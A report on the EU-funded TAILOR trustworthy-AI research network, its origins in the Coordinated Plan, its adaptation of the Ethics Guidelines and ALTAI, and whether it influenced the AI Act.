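# The TAILOR research network and EU policy on trustworthy AI

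## What TAILOR was and the EU plan that created it

TAILOR was a network of European artificial intelligence (AI) research centres that the European Union funded from September 2020 to August 2024. Its full name was "Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization", and Fredrik Heintz, an AI researcher at Linköping University in Sweden, coordinated it. "Trustworthy AI" is a term from EU policy. An expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, defined it in 2019 as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. TAILOR's task was to supply the science behind that definition. Since the network grew out of a policy idea, a natural question is whether its research in turn changed EU law on AI or which research the EU pays for.

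### The network

The Commission gave TAILOR €12 million from Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014 to 2020. The figure comes from *L’UE face au défi de l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), a special report on EU AI policy by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. TAILOR's first periodic report, *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, on the Commission's public research database CORDIS, counts 54 partners in 20 countries, plus around 100 further laboratories that joined as network members. Most partners were research centres, and a few were large companies. An even split of the grant would give each partner about €222,000, or some €55,000 a year over four years, which is enough to connect research groups but not to employ many people.

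TAILOR's name refers to three approaches to AI. Learning means extracting patterns from data, reasoning means drawing conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge, and optimisation means searching for the best solution under given constraints. TAILOR's researchers attributed part of the distrust in AI to "black-box" methods that rely on data alone and whose workings people cannot inspect. They held that trustworthy systems had to combine all three approaches.

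The network had four instruments:

- a strategic roadmap, which set out the main research challenges;
- five basic research programmes, in which groups from different countries worked on those challenges;
- a connectivity fund, which paid for joint projects and longer research visits and was open to network members as well as partners;
- collaboration activities such as staff exchanges, training events and joint supervision of PhD students.

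In the first 18 months, the partners produced more than 100 scientific articles and rated more than 50 of them as top-level. TAILOR reported that "more than 14" had authors from two or more partners. That is a modest share for a project that, according to CORDIS, was meant to bring isolated groups together and reduce fragmentation. The COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious possible explanation, since the partners held no in-person project meetings in that period.

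TAILOR started on 1 September 2020, but two partner institutions give different end dates. The Slovenian partner's page, the Jožef Stefan Institute's *TAILOR*, gives 31 August 2023, 36 months after the start. The project record of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), *H2020*, marks TAILOR as finished and gives 31 August 2024. The auditors also list it as running from 2020 to 2024. TAILOR was therefore originally due to end in 2023 but actually ended in 2024, after 48 months. The pandemic probably accounts for the extra year, because it blocked the visits and exchanges that a large part of the project depended on.

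### The Coordinated Plan and the ICT-48 call

TAILOR's political origins go back to October 2017, when the heads of government of the member states asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission proposed a strategy in April 2018 and adopted the Coordinated Plan on AI that December. The plan aimed to make the EU the world's leading region for developing and deploying AI that is "cutting-edge, ethical and secure". It contained 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states.

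It had to be a joint plan because of how the EU treaties divide the work. Member states have the main responsibility for promoting innovation in AI. The EU can support and coordinate them, and it runs a research programme of its own, but it does not direct national research budgets. The plan therefore worked mostly through investment targets:

- €20 billion of public and private investment in total over 2018–2020, and €20 billion a year over the following decade;
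- within that, €1.5 billion of EU research funding over 2018–2020, and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

The 2021 revision kept these targets and added measures under four broad objectives. It named seven priority sectors, including health, mobility and agriculture, and described the goal as an ecosystem of "excellence and trust".

The pairing of excellence and trust predates the revision. Heintz's October 2020 slide presentation, *AI och EUs digitala framtid*, summarised the White Paper on AI that the Commission had published that February. The summary put research networks, skills and support for small firms under excellence, and a future legal framework, with requirements for high-risk applications in particular, under trust. TAILOR's funding came from the excellence side and its subject from the trust side, so it would have to influence research funding and law through different parts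 of the Commission's policy.

The Commission chose networks of research centres because Europe's researchers were productive but scattered, and because it could build networks without authority over national programmes. The European Court of Auditors notes that the EU published more peer-reviewed AI papers than any other region in 2022, while private investment had trailed the United States and China since 2015. According to the auditors, the networks were the only means by which the Commission intended to encourage coordination between national programmes, so it was relying on a few grants for a large task.

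The grants came through the Horizon 2020 call ICT-48, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres". Linköping University (2020) announced on 19 March 2020 that the call would fund four networks and one coordinating project, with a total budget of €50 million. Each network received €12 million. AI4Media worked on media and disinformation, ELISE on machine learning, HumanE-AI-Net on human-centred AI and TAILOR on trustworthy AI. VISION, which coordinated the four, received €2 million. More than 130 universities and organisations applied to join TAILOR alone. Members of CLAIRE, a European association of AI researchers in which Heintz had a leading role, had initiated three of the four networks. CLAIRE's leader, Holger Hoos, coordinated VISION.

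### What the auditors found

The Court of Auditors published its assessment in May 2024, three months before TAILOR ended. It covered the coordination of the two plans and EU research funding for AI up to 2022, but not the text of the AI Act. The auditors judged the plans comprehensive and comparable to those of the United States and the United Kingdom, but were much more critical of the results.

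| Target | Outcome according to the auditors |
|---|---|
| €20 billion of total investment, 2018–2020 | Exceeded, but the gap with the United States more than doubled |
| €1.5 billion of EU research funding, 2018–2020 | €1.4 billion |
| €2 billion of EU funding, 2021–2022 | €1.4 billion |
| €20 billion of total investment a year after 2020 | Target unchanged since 2018 despite the growing gap |

The European Court of Auditors reported that by 2020 the EU trailed the United States by more than €10 billion a year. The shortfall of €0.6 billion in 2021–2022 arose because the EU adopted Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, only in April 2021, so the Commission could sign very few AI grants that year.

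In its formal replies, the European Commission (2024) disputed the last figure and put EU funding for AI in 2021–2022 at more than €3 billion, over twice the auditors' number. The auditors added up signed grants and identified AI projects by searching for keywords in their titles, which misses projects that use AI but don't mention it in the title. The Commission counted money mobilised in calls for proposals and used a newer tagging system that records AI in every part of Horizon Europe. The auditors' figure is probably too low as a measure of total EU spending on AI, and the Commission's is a poor guide to how much had reached researchers by the end of 2022.

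Coordination with the member states had "limited effects". Only ten countries had published a national AI strategy by the plan's deadline of June 2019, and four still had none in mid-2023. A group of national experts was the only body coordinating the plans, and it reviewed none of their research agenda except some initiatives on AI infrastructure. Twenty of the 38 actions the Commission had set itself for 2021 and 2022 were late.

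Some of the auditors' criticism applies directly to TAILOR. They observed that the EU plans called for more research investment without naming research priorities, whereas the American plans set out priorities after several rounds of consultation. Without stated priorities, the European networks had considerable room to set their own, which is one reason TAILOR's instruments included a roadmap. The auditors also pointed out that industry neither helped design the calls for the networks nor co-financed them. In the United States, companies help pay for the AI institutes that federal agencies have set up since 2020. TAILOR did have companies among its partners, and in its first 18 months it co-organised workshops on AI in the public sector, mobility and healthcare, but this does not answer the criticism about co-financing.

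The most far-reaching finding was that the Commission had no performance indicators for its AI grants and did not track what they contributed to the European AI ecosystem. It also did not collect data on results after Horizon 2020 projects ended, because the grant agreements did not require it. TAILOR was a Horizon 2020 project, so anyone who wants to know what became of its results cannot rely on routine official follow-up and has to look for evidence of them in the policy documents.

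The Commission accepted that the 2018 investment target could "no longer serve as a benchmark" and promised a new one. It refused to set national targets, which it thought would fragment investment further, and rejected AI-specific performance indicators as a burden on grant holders. The member states' ministers mostly agreed. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), they warned against prescriptive national targets but asked the Commission to consider whether AI-specific indicators were necessary. They also called for a revision of the 2021 plan and welcomed the Commission's intention to adopt an "Apply AI Strategy" centred on deployment. The Commission published an AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, with computing capacity as a main concern, and the Apply AI Strategy that October, more than a year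 after TAILOR closed.

### The order of events

Three policy documents matter for judging TAILOR's influence. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by the expert group, set out seven non-binding requirements for AI systems. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, is a checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems against those requirements. The AI Act is the EU regulation that sets legal duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

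| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Commission appoints the expert group |
| December 2018 | The Commission adopts the Coordinated Plan |
| **April 2019** | **The expert group publishes the Ethics Guidelines** |
| March 2020 | The Commission selects TAILOR under the ICT-48 call |
| **July 2020** | **The expert group publishes ALTAI** |
| 1 September 2020 | TAILOR begins |
| **April 2021** | **The Commission proposes the AI Act** and revises the Coordinated Plan |
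| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force; TAILOR ends |

TAILOR cannot have shaped the Ethics Guidelines or ALTAI, since both existed before its work began. The applicants could not have seen the final ALTAI when they applied, although the last chapter of the Ethics Guidelines already contained an assessment list.

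The White Paper had suggested rules for high-risk applications half a year before TAILOR started, and the proposal for the AI Act came less than eight months after the start. The network's research findings seem unlikely to have entered the proposal in that time. If TAILOR did influence the law, it more likely did so during the negotiations between April 2021 and December 2023, or afterwards, as the Act was put into practice.

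### What would count as influence

Claims that research influenced policy tend to rest on one of three kinds of evidence, and they differ a great deal in strength.

**Shared people** means that the same individuals took part in both the research and the policymaking. Heintz is the clearest case, because he was already a member of the Commission's expert group when TAILOR won its grant, as Linköping University mentioned in its announcement. His double role shows that ideas could pass between the two, but not which ideas did or in which direction. The dates suggest that ideas first went from policy to research, because the expert group published its Guidelines before TAILOR existed. Heintz also had a leading role in CLAIRE and ran the graduate school of a large Swedish AI programme. If one of his ideas appeared in a later EU text, it could have come from any of these roles, and might have appeared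 even if the Commission had never funded TAILOR.

**Shared vocabulary** means that the research and the policy text use the same terms. TAILOR's stated purpose was to make AI systems "reliable, safe, transparent and respectful of human agency", and the requirements that Heintz listed in his slides include safety, transparency and human agency. But TAILOR took its central term, "trustworthy AI", from EU policy, and the drafters of later EU documents may have taken it from the same source. The terms would match even if no EU policymaker had read a TAILOR paper.

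**Documented uptake** means that a policy text cites research, adopts it, or can be shown to derive from it. A standard that adopts a definition from a TAILOR paper would qualify. So would a research call that repeats a challenge from the TAILOR roadmap, if drafts or consultation records show where the wording came from. The research must predate the policy text, and the shared content must be specific enough that a common source is unlikely.

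This test is demanding and will miss some real influence. A researcher may persuade an official to drop an unworkable clause without being cited, and the Commission's lack of follow-up on Horizon 2020 results makes such cases even harder to find. Without documentation, influence is unproven, but it may still have occurred. A citation shows that the drafters knew of the work, but they might have written the same sentence without it.

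## How TAILOR turned the Ethics Guidelines and ALTAI into research questions

TAILOR took its subject from the Ethics Guidelines and the ALTAI checklist. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, wrote both. The two documents list properties a trustworthy AI system should have. They contain much less on how to measure those properties or build them into software, and TAILOR's researchers worked on both problems.

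### From a definition to seven requirements

The Guidelines define a trustworthy system as one that is lawful, ethical and robust. A system that complies with the law can still be unethical, because legislation lags behind technology, and a well-meant system can still do harm if it is unreliable. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* that the expert group's Guidelines cover only the ethical and robust parts, so an organisation that follows them still has to check separately that it complies with the law.

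The group then derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results. Principles this broad give a developer little to work with, so the group turned them into seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and can supervise the system.
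- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate and reliable, withstands attacks and has a fallback plan.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data, checks data quality and controls access.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and understand the system's results and know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
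- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on the environment, work and democracy.
- **Accountability:** outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

### What ALTAI users do

More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of the Guidelines' original assessment list between 26 June and 1 December 2019, according to Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020). They could fill in an online survey, give an in-depth interview or comment through the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. The High-Level Expert Group on AI reports in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the feedback concerned feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules. The group shortened the list, removed duplicates, separated legal obligations from recommendations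 and let users skip questions that did not apply to them. The revised list, ALTAI, is voluntary, and organisations may add or leave out questions to suit their sector.

The list still has 69 main questions by Borg and colleagues' numbering, many with sub-questions. Technical robustness and safety accounts for 21 of the 69, and transparency for only five.

Two sources describe how to use the web version: the instructions in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, and an account of three health projects by Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. The process has five steps:

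1. The organisation assesses the system's impact on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and the rights of children. This happens outside the tool.
2. It puts together a team of developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system.
3. The team answers the questions for each requirement. One question, for example, is whether there is a "stop" button or another safe way to abort an operation.
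4. The team rates its own compliance with each requirement from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate").
5. The tool produces a diagram of the seven scores and a list of recommendations, which only the organisation can see.

The scores reflect the organisation's opinion of its own work. The expert group does not guarantee that a system with good scores meets the requirements.

### People in both groups

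At least two members of the expert group, Heintz and Barry O'Sullivan, had ties to TAILOR. Heintz was TAILOR's coordinator. O'Sullivan, the group's vice-chair, was a professor at University College Cork, which became a core TAILOR partner. His team built the prototype of ALTAI's web tool, as the university announced when the checklist came out.

The tool went online in July 2020, about six weeks before TAILOR began, so it was not a TAILOR result. Science Foundation Ireland helped to pay for the website. The expert group's mandate also ended in July 2020, according to the European Commission. Heintz and O'Sullivan could bring the group's ideas into TAILOR, but any TAILOR findings that reached policymakers had to do so without going through the group.

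### Seven requirements, six dimensions

In a 2022 draft of TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, the network's researchers listed the seven requirements and announced that they would discuss each in turn. The chapter that follows has six "dimensions" instead. Matching the two lists by content gives this picture:

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Closest TAILOR dimension | What changed |
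|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | Parts of it appear in the research on autonomous agents |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety and robustness | Reproducibility moved to accountability |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy | Focus on privacy risks and anonymisation, little on data quality |
| Transparency | Explainability | Focus on explaining results, little on telling people that they face a machine |
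| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, equity and justice | Focus on bias, little on accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability | Focus on energy use and carbon emissions, not on jobs or democracy |
| Accountability | Accountability and reproducibility | Now includes whether others can repeat an experiment and get the same result |

TAILOR mostly kept the parts of the Guidelines that computer scientists can define and measure. That is a reasonable choice for a network of AI researchers, but it means TAILOR's dimensions cover less than the Guidelines do.

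Human oversight, the missing dimension, matters most because it is the Guidelines' main safeguard when a system goes wrong. The TAILOR researchers who studied how AI agents decide what to do still wanted humans to oversee autonomous behaviour, and they proposed "adjustable autonomy", in which an agent judges whether it should make a decision alone and asks a human if not. Self-driving cars already hand control back to the driver when they cannot handle a situation. TAILOR's researchers wanted agents to ask for supervision also when they consider a decision questionable or unethical.

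This covers only part of oversight, because the machine determines when to involve a human. An agent that fails to detect a problem will not request help, and that is when people most need to be able to step in on their own initiative. One example is SMIRK, a research prototype of an emergency braking system that Borg and colleagues used to test ALTAI. SMIRK compares each camera image with its training images. If an image is too unfamiliar, SMIRK treats its result as unreliable and prompts the driver to take over. This is a simple form of adjustable autonomy, but SMIRK lacks one of the controls on ALTAI's list, a procedure for the driver to abort a braking decision as the system makes it.

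TAILOR's work on "social contexts" fills a little more of the gap. It dealt with agents that negotiate and cooperate with each other and with people. Such agents would explain their intentions, model what their human partners believe and want, and work in teams in which a human can take over, all of which would make supervision easier. ALTAI's questions on human agency, however, are largely about whether users rely on AI too much, become attached to it or mistake it for a person. The draft roadmap has little on these effects, which left TAILOR with hardly any research programme for human agency, though it had one for part of human oversight.

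### Assess, repair, design

For every dimension, TAILOR wanted methods for assessing whether an existing system complies with the Guidelines, repairing it if it does not, and designing new systems that comply from the start. ALTAI supports assessment through a questionnaire and gives general advice on what to improve, whereas TAILOR was looking for technical methods. For privacy, a researcher could assess a system by testing whether an attacker can work out whose data it was trained on, and repair it by anonymising the data and retraining the system. A better-designed new system would use a learning algorithm with privacy constraints built in.

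Fairness is harder, because people first have to agree on what to measure. Suppose a company receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and has to decide whom to interview. Fifty applicants in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. One common definition of fairness, equal selection rates, requires the company to interview the same share of each group. Another, equal true positive rates, requires it to interview the same share of the *qualified* applicants in each group. The table compares three ways of choosing.

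| Rule | Interviewed from A | Interviewed from B | Selection rates (A, B) | True positive rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview exactly the qualified applicants | 50 qualified | 30 qualified | 50%, 30% | 100%, 100% |
| Interview 40% of each group, qualified applicants first | 40 qualified | 30 qualified, 10 unqualified | 40%, 40% | 80%, 100% |
| Interview 40% of each group, with equal true positive rates | 40 qualified | 24 qualified, 16 unqualified | 40%, 40% | 80%, 80% |

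Interviewing exactly the qualified applicants satisfies the second definition but violates the first. Interviewing 40% of each group satisfies the first but violates the second. Ten qualified people in group A miss out, while ten unqualified people in group B get an interview. The company can also satisfy both definitions. If it interviews 40% of each group, it has to turn away at least six qualified applicants from group B, as in the last row of the table. If it has room for 50% of each group, it can interview everyone who is qualified, along with 20 unqualified applicants from group B. Both solutions give unqualified applicants in group B a chance of an interview that those in group A do not have.

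The difficulty does not depend on these particular numbers. If *p* is the qualified share of a group, then

selection rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate,

where the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who get an interview. Suppose that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Their selection rates then differ by the gap between those two rates multiplied by the difference in *p*. When *p* differs, the selection rates can match only if qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of an interview, in which case the company might as well draw lots.

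Arithmetic alone is not enough to determine which rule is fair. If the company's records understate the abilities of group B because past managers rated its members harshly, the figure "30 qualified" is itself biased, and equal true positive rates would hide the bias. TAILOR's researchers noted that bias can come from the training data, the algorithm or the way people interpret the results, so they wanted methods that identify the causes of a difference between groups as well as its size.

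One of ALTAI's questions requires developers to state their definition of fairness, but the list offers no definitions to choose from, which Borg and colleagues called a major issue. The fictional company in their test defined fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups. A company could defend any of the three interview rules with that definition. Rajamäki and colleagues received more helpful recommendations, which were to define fairness, consult the affected communities about the definition and set quantitative measures for it. Consultation can change the outcome, since research summarised in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) has found that stakeholders' ideas of fairness often differ from the usual practice of AI experts.

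ALTAI's question therefore leaves room for researchers to work out which definitions of fairness conflict and what trade-offs each involves, to find ways to correct biased systems, and to build a chosen definition into new ones. TAILOR's researchers observed that there was no systematic approach to the last task for common uses such as classification, recommendation and resource allocation. They also listed the choice of fairness measure as an open question for industry. Research can inform that choice, but the choice is partly ethical and legal.

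### Criticism from the workshop and from users

Participants raised a similar objection at a workshop on AI in the public sector, which TAILOR organised with CLAIRE and VISION on 7 and 9 September 2021. *Report on the key findings from the Theme Development Workshop* (Balzert-Walter, Bomhof and colleagues, 2021) describes the participants as experts from public institutions, industry and academia. According to TAILOR's summary in the draft roadmap, they still considered the seven requirements valid and relevant but wanted clearer definitions. They also argued that fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability all depend on context, so developers should study a system together with the people and institutions around it.

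The interview example supports them. If a benefits office used the same kind of software to choose whom to investigate for fraud, being selected would be a burden instead of an opportunity. The office would have to worry most about investigating innocent people, so equal false positive rates might matter more for meeting the same requirement than equal true positive rates.

Published tests of ALTAI support the demand for context. Borg and colleagues found most of the list applicable to SMIRK, but they set aside every question on societal and environmental well-being because they thought a parts supplier could not address these issues alone. They recommended separate versions for different industries and stages of development, and a clearer structure with less repetition. Their company was fictional, so the study shows whether the questions make sense to engineers, but not whether answering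 them changes a real product.

Rajamäki and colleagues applied ALTAI to three pilots of health technology for older people, and the partners found it reliable and easy to use. Only one person per pilot filled in the questionnaire, and all of them belonged to the project whose technology they were assessing. Fairness produced 43 recommendations, more than any other requirement, but it was not necessarily the pilots' weakest point, since the fairness section is also one of the longest.

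The scoring has drawn more serious criticism. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, found that users cannot tell how much each answer contributes to the final scores. They also objected that an organisation can skip the fundamental rights assessment, or do badly in it, without much effect on its result. The scores and the recommendations do not always match. Technical robustness and safety was the lowest-scoring requirement in the health pilots, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports the same mismatch for human oversight and societal well-being. The expert group's disclaimer is a fair reply to anyone who treats the scores as a certificate, but it does not answer this complaint, because the stated purpose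 of the scores is to help organisations find areas to improve.

In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) respond to critics who worry that checklists in general lead people to tick the boxes and stop thinking. They argue that this depends on how people use the list. They built a training course around ALTAI's requirements and tried it in eleven sessions with just over 430 participants, including engineers, students, ethics reviewers and policymakers. Small groups discuss a realistic case, decide which problems are serious and assign each one to a requirement. They then choose practical measures from a catalogue, usually no more than eight, which forces them to set priorities. The catalogue supplies some of the concrete advice that ALTAI lacks. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what participants learned, so the sessions show that the method is workable but not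 that it leads to better systems.

The sessions also showed that participants often assigned the same problem to different requirements. Lawyers tended to start with privacy and discrimination, and engineers with robustness and safety. If companies do the same when they fill in ALTAI, their scores are hard to compare. TAILOR faced a related problem when it divided its research by dimension, and its researchers acknowledged that the dimensions can conflict. For example, removing personal details from data protects privacy but can make a system's decisions less fair or harder to explain.

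### The TAILOR Handbook

Workshop participants wanted clearer definitions, which fitted TAILOR's own task of writing a Handbook on Trustworthy AI. The network planned two versions, for June 2022 and June 2024 (months 22 and 46 of the project). CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* describes the handbook as a collection of the field's major scientific and technical terms. The handbook gives an overview of each ethical dimension and then explains the related concepts.

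In the Handbook entry TAILOR's *Trustworthy AI*, Francesca Pratesi and Umberto Straccia adopted the expert group's three-component definition of trustworthy AI and noted that they had adapted the text from the Guidelines. Their main addition was the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard ethics", which concerns what the law ought to be, and "soft ethics", which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law already requires. The reuse of the Guidelines' text shows that they influenced TAILOR, but it is not evidence that TAILOR influenced them.

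## TAILOR and the AI Act

EU legislators also drew on the Ethics Guidelines when they wrote the AI Act, and acknowledged this in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. *Recital 7*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that "it is important to recall the 2019 Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI", but calls the seven requirements "non-binding". Both recitals credit the expert group. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU regulation, likewise concludes that the group influenced the Act, as did data protection and product safety law. The Guidelines are therefore the obvious explanation for resemblances between the Act and TAILOR's work.

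### From ethical requirement to legal duty

A company can ignore a bad ALTAI score, but to sell a high-risk AI system in the EU it will have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. According to the European Commission, the provider, usually the developer, must carry out a "conformity assessment", and for some systems an independent body has to do it. The provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial change, enter the system in an EU database and report serious incidents. Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

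The Act applies these duties to far fewer systems than the Guidelines address. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Most AI systems fall into neither group. The Act also exempts research and prototyping before a product reaches the market, and this exemption covers most of what a network like TAILOR produces.

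Vague wording matters more in a law than in a checklist. The user of a checklist can decide what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, but under the Act an authority or a court may disagree with the provider's choice. Harmonised standards are supposed to reduce this uncertainty. The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to describe in technical detail how a provider can comply, and their joint committee JTC 21 writes the text. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may use other methods, but then they have to prove compliance themselves.

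### The high-risk duties and TAILOR's dimensions

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. Four of TAILOR's six dimensions have a counterpart among them.

| Article | What the provider must do | Closest TAILOR dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable" | Safety and robustness, in part |
| 10 | Use suitable data and detect, prevent and reduce bias | Fairness, equity and justice |
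| 11 | Write technical documentation | Accountability and reproducibility |
| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Accountability and reproducibility |
| 13 | Give users enough information to interpret the output | Explainability |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | None |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Safety and robustness |

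Software that filters job applications is high-risk, so the supplier in the interview example would have duties under Article 10. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the supplier must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. It must also state what the data are supposed to measure. A supplier that based the figure "30 qualified" on past managers' ratings would have to disclose that. But Article 10 does not define fairness, so the supplier could aim for equal selection rates or equal true positive rates, the same choice that ALTAI leaves open.

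Privacy has no article of its own in this list because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already makes it binding. The GDPR and the AI Act overlap on bias. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. TAILOR's researchers had proposed measuring how anonymisation affects fairness. Such measurements can show how much fairness is lost by protecting privacy, but legislators still have to decide how much loss to accept.

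Human oversight is the Act's largest addition to TAILOR's list. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The adjustable autonomy that TAILOR's researchers proposed would meet only part of this duty, because the agent decides when to involve a human.

The Act's provisions on explainability go further than Article 13. People can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. TAILOR's 2022 draft roadmap listed standards and metrics for how well humans understand an explanation among the open research problems, so legislators created this right before researchers had an agreed way to measure that understanding.

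Sustainability remains mostly voluntary under the AI Act. *Article 95* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to facilitate codes of conduct on matters such as energy-efficient training, with clear objectives and performance indicators. Companies do not have to sign these codes. TAILOR's researchers wanted developers to treat energy efficiency as a design metric, alongside accuracy. They cited an estimate that developing a single language model could emit more than 626,000 pounds of CO2, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes.

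The voluntary approach has two exceptions, neither of which sets a limit on energy use. Providers of general-purpose models must document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. The SDIA, an alliance concerned with the environmental footprint of digital infrastructure, points out that the Commission must also request standards on the resource use of high-risk systems and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but it still considers the companies' own obligations meagre.

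### From proposal to adoption

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council of member state governments adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

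TAILOR's researchers wrote the draft roadmap during these negotiations but treated the proposal as settled. They used its category of high-risk applications, quoted its passage on discrimination and wanted to guide technical requirements "into the new regulatory framework". Their stated aim was to influence the Commission's future work programmes, which concern research funding. They came closest to legal reform when they planned to explore legal answers to unfair algorithmic decisions and to suggest additions to existing guidelines.

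The AI Act and TAILOR's roadmap both address foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, on what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. TAILOR had not planned for them either, and its researchers added a section to the roadmap because the models had become so prominent since the network applied for its grant.

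Both texts deal with opaque models that others build on, but they propose different remedies. TAILOR's researchers wanted Europe to train its own models, serve smaller languages better and combine language models with formal reasoning. They noted that multilingual models covered at most about 100 of the world's 7,000 languages. The Act obliges providers to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

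The evidence suggests that TAILOR's work and the chapter developed in parallel. TAILOR took the term "foundation models" from a 2021 report by Stanford researchers that legislators could also read, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the subject hard to overlook. The chapter includes none of TAILOR's more distinctive proposals.

### Where documented uptake could appear

There is no proof that the AI Act drew on TAILOR's research. Evidence would most likely be in six sets of records, which have not yet been systematically checked for TAILOR's name and papers. The dates and purposes of these records limit what a reference in them could prove.

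| Record | Timing | What a reference to TAILOR could show |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's impact assessment | Published with the proposal in April 2021 | Influence on the first draft, from less than eight months of work |
| Consultation on the proposal | 2021 | What TAILOR asked for, but not whether legislators agreed |
| Reports by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service | Throughout | That Commission scientists used the research |
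| Standards and drafts from JTC 21 | From June 2021 | Influence on how companies comply |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Drafting began after TAILOR ended | Influence of earlier papers |
| The Act's scientific panel | Formed after TAILOR ended | Shared people |

The Joint Research Centre influenced TAILOR, but no influence in the other direction is known. TAILOR's researchers analysed the 2021 index of AI Watch, the centre's monitoring service, when they prepared their roadmap.

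JTC 21 offers researchers the best opening, because its members write the technical detail that legislators left out. Its members include academics such as Davenport of the University of Bath, who leads one of its working groups and gave the presentation *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). But national standards bodies appoint the experts, who must work for the benefit of Europe as a whole and keep drafts confidential. A TAILOR researcher on the committee would therefore not represent TAILOR, and outsiders would struggle to trace an idea from a paper to a clause in a standard.

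Influence is also hard to attribute when researchers work at universities that took part in TAILOR. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) set out how JTC 21 could make AI testing more reliable. They work in a department at Sapienza University of Rome that took part in TAILOR. A proposal of theirs adopted by the committee would count as TAILOR's influence only if the idea came from TAILOR's research rather than the department's other work.

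### Heintz's case for expertise in lawmaking

Heintz thought that researchers should have more say in legislation. Linköping University (2022) published his views on 30 September 2022, when Parliament and the Council had yet to adopt their positions. His argument has four steps:

1. Laws and standards on AI must rest on knowledge of AI.
2. Legal specialists write many of the proposals in the EU and its member states, and they lack that knowledge.
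3. Researchers know the current state of the field and can share it with lawmakers.
4. Experts should therefore have the opportunity to influence laws and standards.

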